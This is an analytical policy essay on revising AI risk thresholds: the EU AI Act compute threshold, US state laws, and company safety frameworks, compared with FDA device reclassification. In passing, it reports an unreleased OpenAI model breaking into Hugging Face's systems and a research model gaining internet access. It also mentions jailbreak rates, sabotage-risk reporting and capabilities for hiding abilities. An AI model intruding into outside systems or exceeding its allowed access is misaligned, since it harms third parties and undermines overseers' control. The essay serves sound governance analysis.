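A threshold that moves with the largest training run also creates practical problems. A developer who plans a run months ahead can't be sure where the threshold will be when the run ends. A leading company could announce an enormous run to raise the threshold above its own other models. And if the threshold were always one-tenth of the largest run, anyone could multiply it by ten to learn how much compute the leader had used, which companies often keep secret.

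A fixed threshold with regular reviews avoids most of these problems, provided the reviews happen. Erben and colleagues would deal with capable smaller models mainly through other powers and lower the threshold only as a last resort. This is reasonable because lowering it would bring in hundreds of older models along with the few that matter. But it makes it essential that the Commission designate capable models below the threshold. If the Commission raises the threshold without doing so, it will reduce paperwork but widen the gap in coverage.

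### What the Commission has done so far

The European Commission can use a delegated act to change the compute threshold in the EU AI Act or to add capability benchmarks. Article 51 requires it to do so "when necessary", but the Commission judges when that is. The Act's yearly review covers the high-risk list but not the compute threshold.

France and Germany were asking for a higher threshold before the duties applied, to reduce the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief the member states that September. By April 2026 it had still not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

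The European Commission's text of Article 51, current to July 27, 2026, still sets the compute threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations. The amendment that delayed the duties for high-risk systems did not change it.

The Commission also appears to have designated no model. The European Commission's announcement for August 2, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), mentions neither a designation nor a new threshold. The 60-member scientific panel, which can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, had only recently held its first meeting. The Commission had less reason to designate models before August 2 because it could not yet enforce the duties with fines. Once it designates models, Article 52 requires it to keep a public list of those in the tier.

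### Thresholds in American law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, because a fairly small model of that kind might still help someone design a pathogen. The order also required the Commerce Department to update these thresholds regularly, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, before the department had changed either one.

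California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning toward the total. It reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so small companies avoid those duties even if falling training costs bring them over the compute threshold.

California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. Among other things, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance that a model will be covered and whether outsiders can verify that it is. Only the legislature can change the threshold. The EU can change its threshold more quickly but has no fixed date for reviewing it.

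New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, also with a threshold of 10^26 operations. That version added a cost threshold of $100 million. It also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, if their training compute cost more than $5 million. This closed a loophole, because distillation can transfer much of an expensive model's ability with a fraction of the compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

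When Biden signed the 2023 order, no publicly known model had exceeded the US compute threshold. Grok-3 was the first model in Epoch's data to exceed it, in February 2025. If Epoch's median forecast is right, about 30 models will have done so by the time California's first recommendation is due.

### The speed limits on exported computers

The United States has revised a computing threshold many times before. In the 1990s it restricted exports of fast computers, whose speed it measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The table shows the speed above which a company needed a license to sell to civilian buyers in about 50 countries, including China, India and Russia.

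| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, or about 70% a year. It did not change for almost four years, then rose five times in 30 months. A 1997 defense law also required the administration to report to Congress and wait 180 days before the president could raise the computer speed above which exporters had to notify the government of certain sales. In 2000 Congress cut the wait to 60 days. At the growth rate Epoch reports, the compute used in the largest AI training runs more than doubles in 180 days.

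Raising the limit did not fix the measure's flaws. Buyers could link many ordinary computers, each below the limit, into a cluster as powerful as a restricted machine, so the speed of one computer was a poor indicator of the computing power available to its buyer. The formula also scored new mass-market processors so highly that it no longer distinguished specialized supercomputers from ordinary equipment.

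In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with a measure called adjusted peak performance. It counts only high-precision calculations and gives vector processors, which were typical of specialized supercomputers, three times the weight of other processors. The department later had to raise the new limits as well.

Training compute has a similar weakness, because a developer can let a finished model work longer on a hard problem or run many copies of it together without adding to the training total. Raising or lowering the 10^25 threshold would not help with this. Capability benchmarks might help, but before training a developer can only forecast the results.

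## Revising the capability thresholds that AI companies set for themselves

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that ties safeguards to what a model can do. A developer can calculate training compute in advance, but it has to test for a capability and interpret the results. At all three companies, the developer's own employees interpret those results, and the company can also rewrite the threshold.

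### From a described ability to a safeguard

To apply a capability threshold, a company has to judge from tests whether a model has or may have the ability the threshold describes. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches the level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

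To find out whether GPT-6 Astra had reached that level, OpenAI first used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI then built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke both. The threshold refers to "many" systems, so OpenAI still had to decide whether success on these few was enough.

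Deciding whether the safeguards are adequate also takes judgment. OpenAI's framework requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a refusal rate isn't enough to determine what is sufficient. In tests of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in 12 still got past Astra itself, though OpenAI has other protections, such as filters and account monitoring.

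At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of the board, only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models posing similar risks anyway.

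Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a process that begins with early-warning tests and ends with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

### When a company can't rule an ability out

Tests often leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. Because of this, Anthropic's 2025 policy let the company deploy a model with its ordinary protections only if it could show that the model was "sufficiently far away" from every threshold. Otherwise the model needed ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft.

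Anthropic first applied those safeguards on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, though it had not determined that the model could. In one trial, people who used Claude Opus 4 to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. The trial couldn't show that the model had crossed the threshold, because someone with a good plan may still be unable to make a weapon, but the result made it hard to argue that the model was far below the threshold.

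OpenAI made a similar decision about biology two months later, in July 2025. It treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, as having reached the High level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had described in June how it would strengthen safeguards and testing as its models approached that level. OpenAI called the July decision precautionary and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Its public evidence of the model's ability was weaker than Anthropic's, but a precautionary decision needs less proof.

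The same reasoning underlies American medical device law, which can put a device in Class III because too little is known about it. A mistaken precaution is much less of a burden when the safeguards already exist. Anthropic outlined its ASL-3 protections in October 2024, seven months before it needed them. They included filters that check requests and answers as they appear, slower checks for suspicious patterns, and a procedure for quickly closing loopholes.

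OpenAI was less ready for Astra. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that many tasks were still paused 11 days later. Monitoring was using about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI also stopped some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until August 28.

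The threshold was only partly responsible for these delays. OpenAI was also tightening its security because another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Twenty-five days after the first announcement, on September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. It released Astra two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

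Companies have not always treated doubt as a reason for stricter rules. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective judgment than it would like. Under its old policy, a model that crossed the threshold would have required a published argument about the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic published a report on sabotage risk anyway, and so did much of what the threshold required.

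### Rewriting the threshold

In the cases above, a company compared a model with a fixed threshold. Companies also change the thresholds, sometimes without new evidence about any model. The table lists the main changes of 2025 and 2026, including some to the safeguards.

| Date | Change | Reason given | Who decides | How near models were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic adds a threshold for help to state weapons programs, splits its AI research threshold in two, and drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Thresholds don't fall into neat levels | Board | Seven weeks before the first ASL-3 model |
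| April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion | It doesn't fit the definition of severe harm | Leadership | Recent models had reached "medium" |
| April 2025 | OpenAI allows itself to relax safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them | The overall risk would have changed | Leadership | Three months before the first model treated as High in biology |
| May 2025 | Anthropic drops protection against theft by sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 | Few employees could do it, and it adds little risk | Board | Eight days before ASL-3 first applied |
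| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds a level for harmful manipulation and sharpens its definitions | To focus on the most critical threats | Internal bodies | Unclear |
| February 2026 | Anthropic stops promising to keep risk acceptable whatever rivals do | One company's restraint might not make the world safer | Board | Two weeks after it reported trouble ruling out the AI research threshold |
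| April 2026 | Google DeepMind adds "tracked capability levels" in some areas | To track more capabilities | Internal bodies | Unclear |
| May 2026 | Anthropic redefines its threshold for novel weapons | To match the threat better | Board | Unclear |
| July 2026 | Anthropic narrows its AI research threshold | Steady progress is not a runaway | Board | Four months before it said it had met the threshold |
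| August 2026 | OpenAI announces a rewrite of its framework | Models are reaching levels imagined in 2023 | Leadership | 11 days after the first warning about Astra |

Anthropic's board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before approving a change, and the company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. Under OpenAI's framework, leadership makes the final decision on safeguards. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new tracked levels but calls the governance section "thin".

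#### The threshold for AI research

Anthropic has had the most trouble with its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which it revised in March 2025 and three more times between February and July 2026. The February 2026 version referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI improves twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive, which doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant AI improving twice as fast.

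In an example in the current version, developers use three times as much compute each year and make each unit three times as effective, for a ninefold yearly gain. Doubling the rate of progress would mean making two years' progress in one, or a yearly gain of about 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

In July, Anthropic narrowed the threshold further, so that it is met only if progress as a whole accelerates. Suppose that progress would have slowed from ninefold to threefold a year without AI tools, but the tools kept it at ninefold. AI would have doubled the rate, since two years of threefold progress also make ninefold, but the threshold would not be met. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of rapid self-improvement. The distinction is sensible, but it means that AI could account for half the rate of progress without the threshold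 being met.

#### OpenAI's rewrite

OpenAI is rewriting its framework, most of which dates back to 2023, because its models are approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond the framework and covered training as well as release. By early December it appeared not to have published a new version, so the April 2025 thresholds still applied.

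OpenAI has added safeguards through other documents instead. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any run that trains the most advanced models with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would become a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power.

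OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes separate protections for research, use by staff and public release. A model needs a review before it moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

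These changes made the duties stricter without moving any threshold. They also address a weakness in the older approach, which intended most safeguards for release, even though Astra and the model that broke into Hugging Face were dangerous during development. But they make OpenAI's commitments harder to keep track of, because someone who read only the Preparedness Framework would miss the changes.

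### Do companies loosen thresholds as they approach them?

Critics suspect that companies make demanding promises while the danger is distant and weaken them when they become hard to keep. Companies reply that nobody knew enough in 2023 to set good thresholds, and that they should correct a bad one when they learn more. Six of the ten rows in the table include some loosening. Anthropic or OpenAI made all six of these changes, each either in the months before a model reached a threshold or after one had come close.

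This timing fits the critics' account, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. A company studies a threshold most carefully when it is about to use it, so honest corrections should also be most common then. Anthropic also published seven versions of its policy between March 2025 and July 2026, so almost any change was bound to come close to some new model. Better tests are whether the reason for a change would have been just as good when the company's models were far from the threshold, and whether the company changed the threshold or only the duties attached to it.

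#### Persuasion

OpenAI's decision on persuasion does poorly on the first question. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that recent models had already reached "medium" for persuasion. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, finds OpenAI's reasoning unconvincing and points to the old Critical level, which described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. Such a model could plausibly cause severe harm. Google DeepMind evidently thought the risk belonged in its framework, since it added a level for harmful manipulation five months later.

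However, dropping the category didn't unblock any releases, because a "medium" rating had never prevented one. At the same time, OpenAI added categories for models that could copy themselves or hide their abilities.

#### Rivals

Both companies have made some commitments depend on what their rivals do. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium". The old limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, so the change was smaller than it seems. OpenAI also promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

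Anthropic went further in February 2026. The first version of its policy had committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic now commits to delay a model only if it has a clear lead in developing highly capable models, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has good safety measures, which it must then match. If several companies have similarly capable models and one is careless, Anthropic doesn't commit to a delay, although it says it would strongly consider a pause.

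Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones could set the pace of development. This might be true, but it isn't evidence that the old thresholds were badly drawn. Rivals already existed when Anthropic made the original commitment in 2023, and the company admits that the situation it fears has not yet arisen. The reply about early mistakes therefore doesn't apply to this change.

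#### Insiders and automated research

The change to the ASL-3 theft protections is easier to defend. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting past a model's restrictions, which is more likely to happen through a general jailbreak than through theft. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in October 2024, when it last rewrote the standard. Instead, it did so eight days before the standard first applied, when keeping the requirement might have delayed a product.

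The AI research threshold is the best evidence for the companies' reply. Its wording was ambiguous, and Anthropic explained each correction. If Anthropic narrowed the threshold to avoid crossing it, the attempt failed, because the company reported in November that it had met the threshold, based on models it expects to build.

By then, though, Anthropic had weakened the consequences of crossing the threshold. At that level, the policy recommends security against capable state attackers for the whole industry. Anthropic's own plan is to run ambitious research projects on security, keep and analyze records of all important AI development, and publish reports on the results.

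OpenAI's handling of Astra is the clearest evidence against the critics. The company applied its Critical threshold as written, even though this delayed its most important product, and announced the rewrite only afterward. In 2025, the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raised concerns that the thresholds for cyberattacks were poor and that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it didn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The Astra case is somewhat reassuring about the threshold, but it doesn't answer the objection about safeguards, since OpenAI itself decided that they were good enough for release.

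On the whole, the companies' reply explains changes to the thresholds better than changes to the duties. Vagueness is a good reason to rewrite a definition, but the most important promises the companies weakened were about what they would do once a model met that definition.

### Outside review

Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out information an outside researcher would need. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. A reviewing organization may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and Anthropic asks it to respond publicly within 30 days. Since July, several reviewers may each examine a different part of the report. About once a year, a separate outside check covers whether Anthropic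 followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot that began in November 2026. Four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models in a secure environment on site. The pilot's rules cover conflicts of interest, disputes and the publication of findings. Google DeepMind says only that it involves outside parties "where required or appropriate".

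A company's judgment also depends on who is there to make it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026, a few weeks before the Astra decision, OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

Most of this review concerns particular models and reports, and AI companies don't need outside approval for a new threshold. The FDA must consult a panel and the public before it moves an established device type to a different risk class, but an AI company can announce a new threshold on the day it takes effect. Outsiders can criticize the threshold then, but they have no formal right to request a different one.

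The law constrains the companies somewhat more than their voluntary policies do, because a company can't remove a legal duty by rewriting its own policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets its duties on catastrophic risk under California and EU law, and Anthropic also covers legal requirements in separate documents.

### Moves down

No company appears to have relaxed a model's safeguards after deciding that an earlier precaution was unnecessary. Neither the change log in Anthropic's policy nor its public record of updates lists such a case. Anthropic called its decision on Claude Opus 4 provisional and so open to reversal. But developers replace models so quickly that they have little reason to spend months proving that an old one was safer than they feared. They can also reduce the burden on users without changing a model's tier. OpenAI, for example,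 plans to adjust Astra's safety checks so that they interrupt less legitimate work.

Companies have loosened the requirements attached to whole abilities. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stricter safeguards for a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help. In October 2024, the company turned that threshold into a "checkpoint", which leads only to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. It had concluded that the ability, at the level first described, did not call for ASL-3. The change log gives no test results to support that conclusion, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic had learned that such models were less dangerous or had only reconsidered the same evidence.

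## Industry influence on tier decisions

An AI company that writes its own safety framework can move a threshold without persuading anyone, but when the law sets the tier, the company has to persuade a regulator, a panel of experts, a court or a legislature. Approved companies sometimes defend a strict tier instead of asking for a lighter one, because they have already met its requirements and complying would cost a newcomer far more.

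### Who wanted which class for contact lenses

Companies took both sides in the early 1980s dispute over rigid gas permeable contact lenses. The Contact Lens Manufacturers Association petitioned the FDA to move the lenses to a lower risk class and sued when the agency refused. Ginsburg's opinion in the case has enough detail to work out what each side wanted.

| Party | Date | Class it favored |
|---|---|---|
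| Manufacturers' association | March 1981 | II |
| FDA's expert panel | April 1981 | II, if the association supplied more material |
| FDA, in its proposal | November 1982 | I |
| Dozens of eye-care professionals | 1982–1983 | A lower class |
| Syntex Ophthalmics and other approved makers | 1982–1983 | III |
| FDA, in its final decision | December 1983 | III |

Syntex was the first company to win premarket approval (PMA) for such a lens, and it dominated the market. The association estimated that approval cost a maker $750,000 to $1 million beyond development costs. In a lower class, a rival could instead have compared its lens with one already on sale. The association strongly hinted in its brief that Syntex was behind the FDA's refusal, but the court made no such finding.

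The companies that wanted lenses in a lower class had a financial interest in the change. According to *The Role of Federal Policy*, many small firms were selling lenses under an exemption meant for clinical trials, which at first set a minimum number of patients but no maximum. Keeping full records on every patient could make these sales unprofitable. Some of the firms seem to have hoped that the FDA would move the lenses to a lower class before asking for any results.

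There is fairly good evidence that the comments affected the decision. The FDA abandoned a proposal it had already published and gave the "comments and oral and written testimony" as its reason. Ginsburg called the approved companies "the principal doomsayers" in that debate. But the agency had doubts from the start. In its proposal, it asked the public whether the data were good enough, and it would have required so many tests of each new lens that a Class I review would have looked much like premarket approval. *The Role of Federal Policy* attributes the lack of change mostly to the complexity of the law and, "to a lesser extent", to opposition from approved firms.

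The approved companies' arguments could be self-serving and still be right. They warned that lenses of this kind could be dangerous, and the FDA concluded that a small change in the plastic might make a lens unsafe. Even the association called it "self-evident" that some mixtures within the group might not be suitable for lenses. Ginsburg wrote that the companies' "apparent interest does not render their comment valueless", which is the best defense of industry's part in these decisions. Companies that have made and tested a product know things about it that a regulator doesn't, but they can also choose which of those things to reveal.

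### Evidence that rivals could not use

An approved lens maker could keep the class strict without lobbying, just by keeping its trial results private. The law barred petitioners and the FDA from citing trade secrets in the maker's PMA application, and there was little public evidence. Each new company therefore had to run its own studies from scratch, and *The Role of Federal Policy* concluded that this gave approved companies "a vested interest" in keeping the barrier high.

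Congress had intended some of this protection. A House report on the 1976 law argued that if competitors could benefit from a company's secret data, the company would lose its advantage and have less reason to innovate. This is a serious argument, because few companies would pay for a trial if their rivals could use the results immediately. Ginsburg compared the rule to patent law, but a patent expires and requires the inventor to publish the invention.

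Congress took a different approach to drugs in 1984, letting makers of generics rely on the original product's approval and letting patent holders extend their patents to make up for time lost to regulatory review. For devices, the six-year rule later put a time limit on secrecy. *The Role of Federal Policy* suggested taxing lenses to pay for independent clinical studies, which would have given newcomers access to evidence without taking it from the companies that had paid for trials.

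### Petitions and lawsuits

Industry petitions have started more moves of medical devices from Class III to Class II than the FDA has. Rogers lists 29 device types that made this move between 1980 and 2015 and had at least one earlier premarket approval (PMA) submission. Companies or industry associations petitioned for 17 of these moves, and Rogers counts the other 12 as the FDA's own initiative. But three of those 12 also followed petitions. The manufacturers' association had petitioned in 1981 for soft and rigid daily-wear contact lenses, and the tacrolimus test moved after a petition about a similar test. Industry therefore helped to start at least 20 of the 29 moves.

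The list suggests that companies have a large say in which device types the FDA examines. A type that no company wants to move may stay in the wrong class because nobody has raised it. The list contains only moves that happened, so it can't show how often the agency refuses a petition.

When a company had petitioned for a move, patents jumped in the year it was announced, and their long-run increase was more than double the increase after moves that the FDA had initiated. This doesn't show that petitioned moves do more good, because a company is most likely to petition when it has a product ready or expects the market to grow, and patents might have risen in those cases anyway. Rogers therefore left petitioned moves out of the main estimates.

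Some companies petition for a lower-risk class even after a product of that type has gone through premarket approval. Centocor did this for blood tests that measure markers of ovarian, prostate and other cancers, probably so that later tests could use the cheaper 510(k) route. A company that plans many new versions can benefit from a lower class even if its rivals benefit too.

#### The suture lawsuit

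In May 1987 United States Surgical Corporation petitioned the FDA to move a type of absorbable surgical suture from Class III to Class II. Its competitor Ethicon, which made a suture of this type called Vicryl, argued against the move before the expert panel, but the panel unanimously supported it. In September 1989 the FDA granted the petition, writing that Class III "constitutes overregulation" for these sutures.

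Ethicon asked the FDA to reconsider, then sued in August 1990. It argued, among other things, that the agency had departed from the standards it had applied to contact lenses. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against Ethicon in April 1991, in *Ethicon, Inc. v. Food and Drug Admin*.

Ethicon may still have gained something from the 1990 letter in which the FDA rejected its request. The agency's 1989 decision had covered sutures made from any mixture of two ingredients. In the letter, the FDA narrowed this to two recipes, which matched Vicryl and another existing suture, Dexon. A rival could now use the lighter review only if it copied one of those recipes. The timing suggests that Ethicon's objections contributed to the change, though the FDA may have had scientific reasons for it.

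The FDA won both lawsuits, one against companies that wanted a lower class and one against a company that wanted to keep a higher one. In each case the court asked only whether the agency had acted reasonably and within the law. Ginsburg saw "substantial merit" in the lens makers' complaint but ruled against them. Because courts are reluctant to overrule the agency, a company has a better chance of changing the result while the FDA is still collecting comments.

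### Expert panels and fees

The specialists who know most about a device have often worked for companies that make such devices. Fortune (2024) carried a KFF Health News investigation into a panel that reviewed Abbott's TriClip heart device. Ten of the 14 voting members had received payments from Abbott or worked on research it supported. The payments and research support totaled about $650,000 from 2016 to 2022, and one member was linked to almost $200,000. These records can't show whether the ties changed anyone's vote.

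In an FDA-funded study, *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings*, Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues (2009) collected records of 310 meetings held from 2001 to early 2008 about particular drugs, vaccines, devices and other products. At 62% of the device meetings, at least one member disclosed a financial conflict.

To test the effect on votes, the study compared members with ties to members without them at the same meeting. For example, if 60% of the members without ties voted for a product, it assumed that each member with a tie had a 60% chance of doing so.

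| Member's tie | Expected votes for the product | Actual votes for it |
|---|---|---|
| To the product's maker | 34.1 | 29 |
| To a competitor | 82.5 | 95 |

The first difference could easily be due to chance. The second was statistically significant, but the members favored a competitor's product, against their apparent financial interest. Lurie and colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier study of drug panels and suggested that financial ties might reflect a generally favorable attitude to industry. Excluding everyone with a conflict would have changed the outcome of seven of 139 meetings. Only one of the seven would have changed from a vote for the product to a vote against it, and the other six involved tied votes.

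These results are less reassuring for devices than for drugs. The researchers dropped 69 of the 101 device meetings from the voting analysis because the main vote in each was on approval with conditions. The FDA's screening may also have kept the people with the strongest ties from voting.

An average over all members can also hide bias in some of them. Milbank Memorial Fund (2016) describes a later study of drug committees that found signs of bias among experts with financial ties to only one company, but not among those with ties to several. A systematic review, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, calls the evidence on members' votes mixed.

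The review found a much clearer pattern among members of the public who speak at the meetings. The odds of favorable testimony were 3.0 to 6.1 times as high for speakers with financial conflicts as for others. Panel members rarely question public speakers. *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* (Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues, 2022) examined 49 device meetings and found that voting members spoke during the public question sessions at only 10. When they did, they often asked about conflicts of interest or the speaker's experience with the device.

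The same study gives some evidence that panel members don't become friendlier to companies over time. Those who had attended more meetings were more likely to vote against approval, with the odds rising by about 10% for each extra meeting. But the study did not test financial ties.

Kyle and Camara point out in *Experts and Financial Ties* that ties to industry may go together with relevant expertise, so excluding everyone with a tie would risk losing that expertise. A company is likely to hire the surgeon who has implanted the most devices, and that surgeon may also be the best person to explain how they fail.

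Little of this evidence concerns moves between classes. Ackerley and colleagues studied meetings about particular products, and Maisel-Campbell and colleagues excluded meetings about reclassification. Ties are also harder to interpret when a panel considers reclassifying a whole device type. A consultant to the maker of an approved device might favor Class III, while a consultant to a newcomer might favor Class II, so not all industry ties should be counted as pressure for lighter rules.

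Companies also pay the FDA to review their products, and the agency collects a lower fee per product when it moves a device type to a lower class. This could in theory discourage such moves, but they appear to save the agency much more in review costs than it loses in fees. The costs and fees that GAO reported for the 2000s suggest that the FDA lost far more money on each PMA application than on each 510(k) submission.

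### Taking the case to Congress

Ginsburg wrote that many of the lens makers' complaints were "better addressed to Congress". Members of a House subcommittee had already questioned FDA officials in 1982 about the "rather unusual" delay in proposing a lower class for the lenses.

The association eventually got the class it had requested for rigid lenses, at least for daily wear, under the 1990 law that reversed the burden of proof. In the order that moved the lenses, FDA (1994) attributed the law to congressional concern that many devices like these "were being over regulated in class III". The lens makers had made almost the same complaint. It is reasonable to suspect they helped persuade Congress, but the similarity doesn't prove it, since Ginsburg and *The Role of Federal Policy* had both expressed sympathy for a lighter class.

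Device makers benefited less from the law's other main requirement, that the FDA settle the class of its older Class III device types. Shortly before the agency finished that work, Medtech Insight's *FDA Calling For More PMAs Than 510(k)s* counted 14 types for which the FDA had required or proposed premarket approval and 10 that it had moved, or proposed to move, to a lower class. Some people complained, but those following the process generally thought the agency had been even-handed. If industry had controlled these decisions, fewer makers would have faced the stricter review.

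### Who pressed for the AI Act amendment

Governments and industry both supported the EU's 2026 amendment to the AI Act. In *Why the EU rewrote its landmark AI law*, Schaefer (2026) traces much of the pressure for simpler digital rules to the 2024 Draghi report, which urged the EU to innovate faster in strategic technologies. Several lobby groups adopted the report's message, including AmCham EU, which represents American companies in the EU, and the ACT Association, a group of small and mid-sized technology companies. In April 2026, American and European industry groups published a joint letter.

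That letter came too late to have prompted the delay to the high-risk duties, which the European Commission had proposed five months earlier, in November 2025. At most, the letter could have strengthened support for the plan or affected details in the final weeks before lawmakers settled the text on May 7. Earlier lobbying may have mattered more.

The exemption for industrial machinery is better evidence of influence than a general call for simpler rules, because a head of government asked for a specific change and got it. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, made the exemption a priority because he wanted Germany's established industries to be able to use AI freely. The final law removed machinery from the direct scope of the high-risk duties. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the amendment, called this the amendment's only substantial deregulatory measure.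 But other governments and Parliament also had to agree, and they may have had their own reasons.

Critics blame major American technology companies for spreading the idea that the Act was holding Europe back. The outcome only partly fits that explanation. The delay benefits both American and European companies that sell high-risk systems. If the large AI developers mainly wanted a delay for their models, they did not get one, because the amendment left the timetable for general-purpose models unchanged, and OpenAI and Anthropic still faced enforcement of those rules from August 2026.

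Pressure for stricter rules also had mixed results. Ståhl and Romani's warning about workers' safety did not stop the machinery exemption, and digital-rights groups thought the EU's wider deregulation drive went too far. But lawmakers and governments who wanted a ban on nudification apps got one in the same negotiation. Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Schaefer that the law's basic ambition had changed less than some commentators claimed.

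### Who wants a higher compute threshold

Governments have been the most visible supporters of a higher compute threshold for AI models. France and Germany asked for one in 2025, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In April 2026, when tens of models were likely to pass the existing threshold in the coming months, Bertuzzi reported that the European Commission had still not committed to an update.

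France's position would help the French company Mistral, because a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would free two of its models, among others, from the presumption of systemic risk. That doesn't make the argument wrong, since Erben and colleagues recommended the same threshold so that regulators could concentrate on the most advanced models.

The leading developers have reasons to want the threshold raised and reasons to want it kept. Their newest models would probably stay above a higher threshold, so raising it would mostly relieve their smaller rivals. This gives them some of the same motive that Syntex had for defending Class III, though a weaker one, because the AI Act's duties cost little compared with training an advanced model and don't keep a rival's model off the market until a regulator approves it. But raising the threshold would also save some work for a leading developer that still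 sells older models, since the original GPT-4 is among the models that would fall below it. These incentives don't show that any leading developer has lobbied for the present threshold.

Developers also hold much of the evidence needed to choose a better threshold. They must notify the Commission when a model passes 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission can learn figures that the public never sees. Researchers and civil society groups who want a different threshold rely largely on estimates of training compute, just as the lens makers' association had to build its case without the approved companies' trials.

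## Designing an AI capability threshold that can be revised

Agencies often don't carry out the rule reviews they promise. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) examined 32 American efforts to revise existing rules, most of them in health, safety and the environment. Six were policies with a review scheduled every two, three or five years, and the researchers couldn't confirm that any agency had carried one out.

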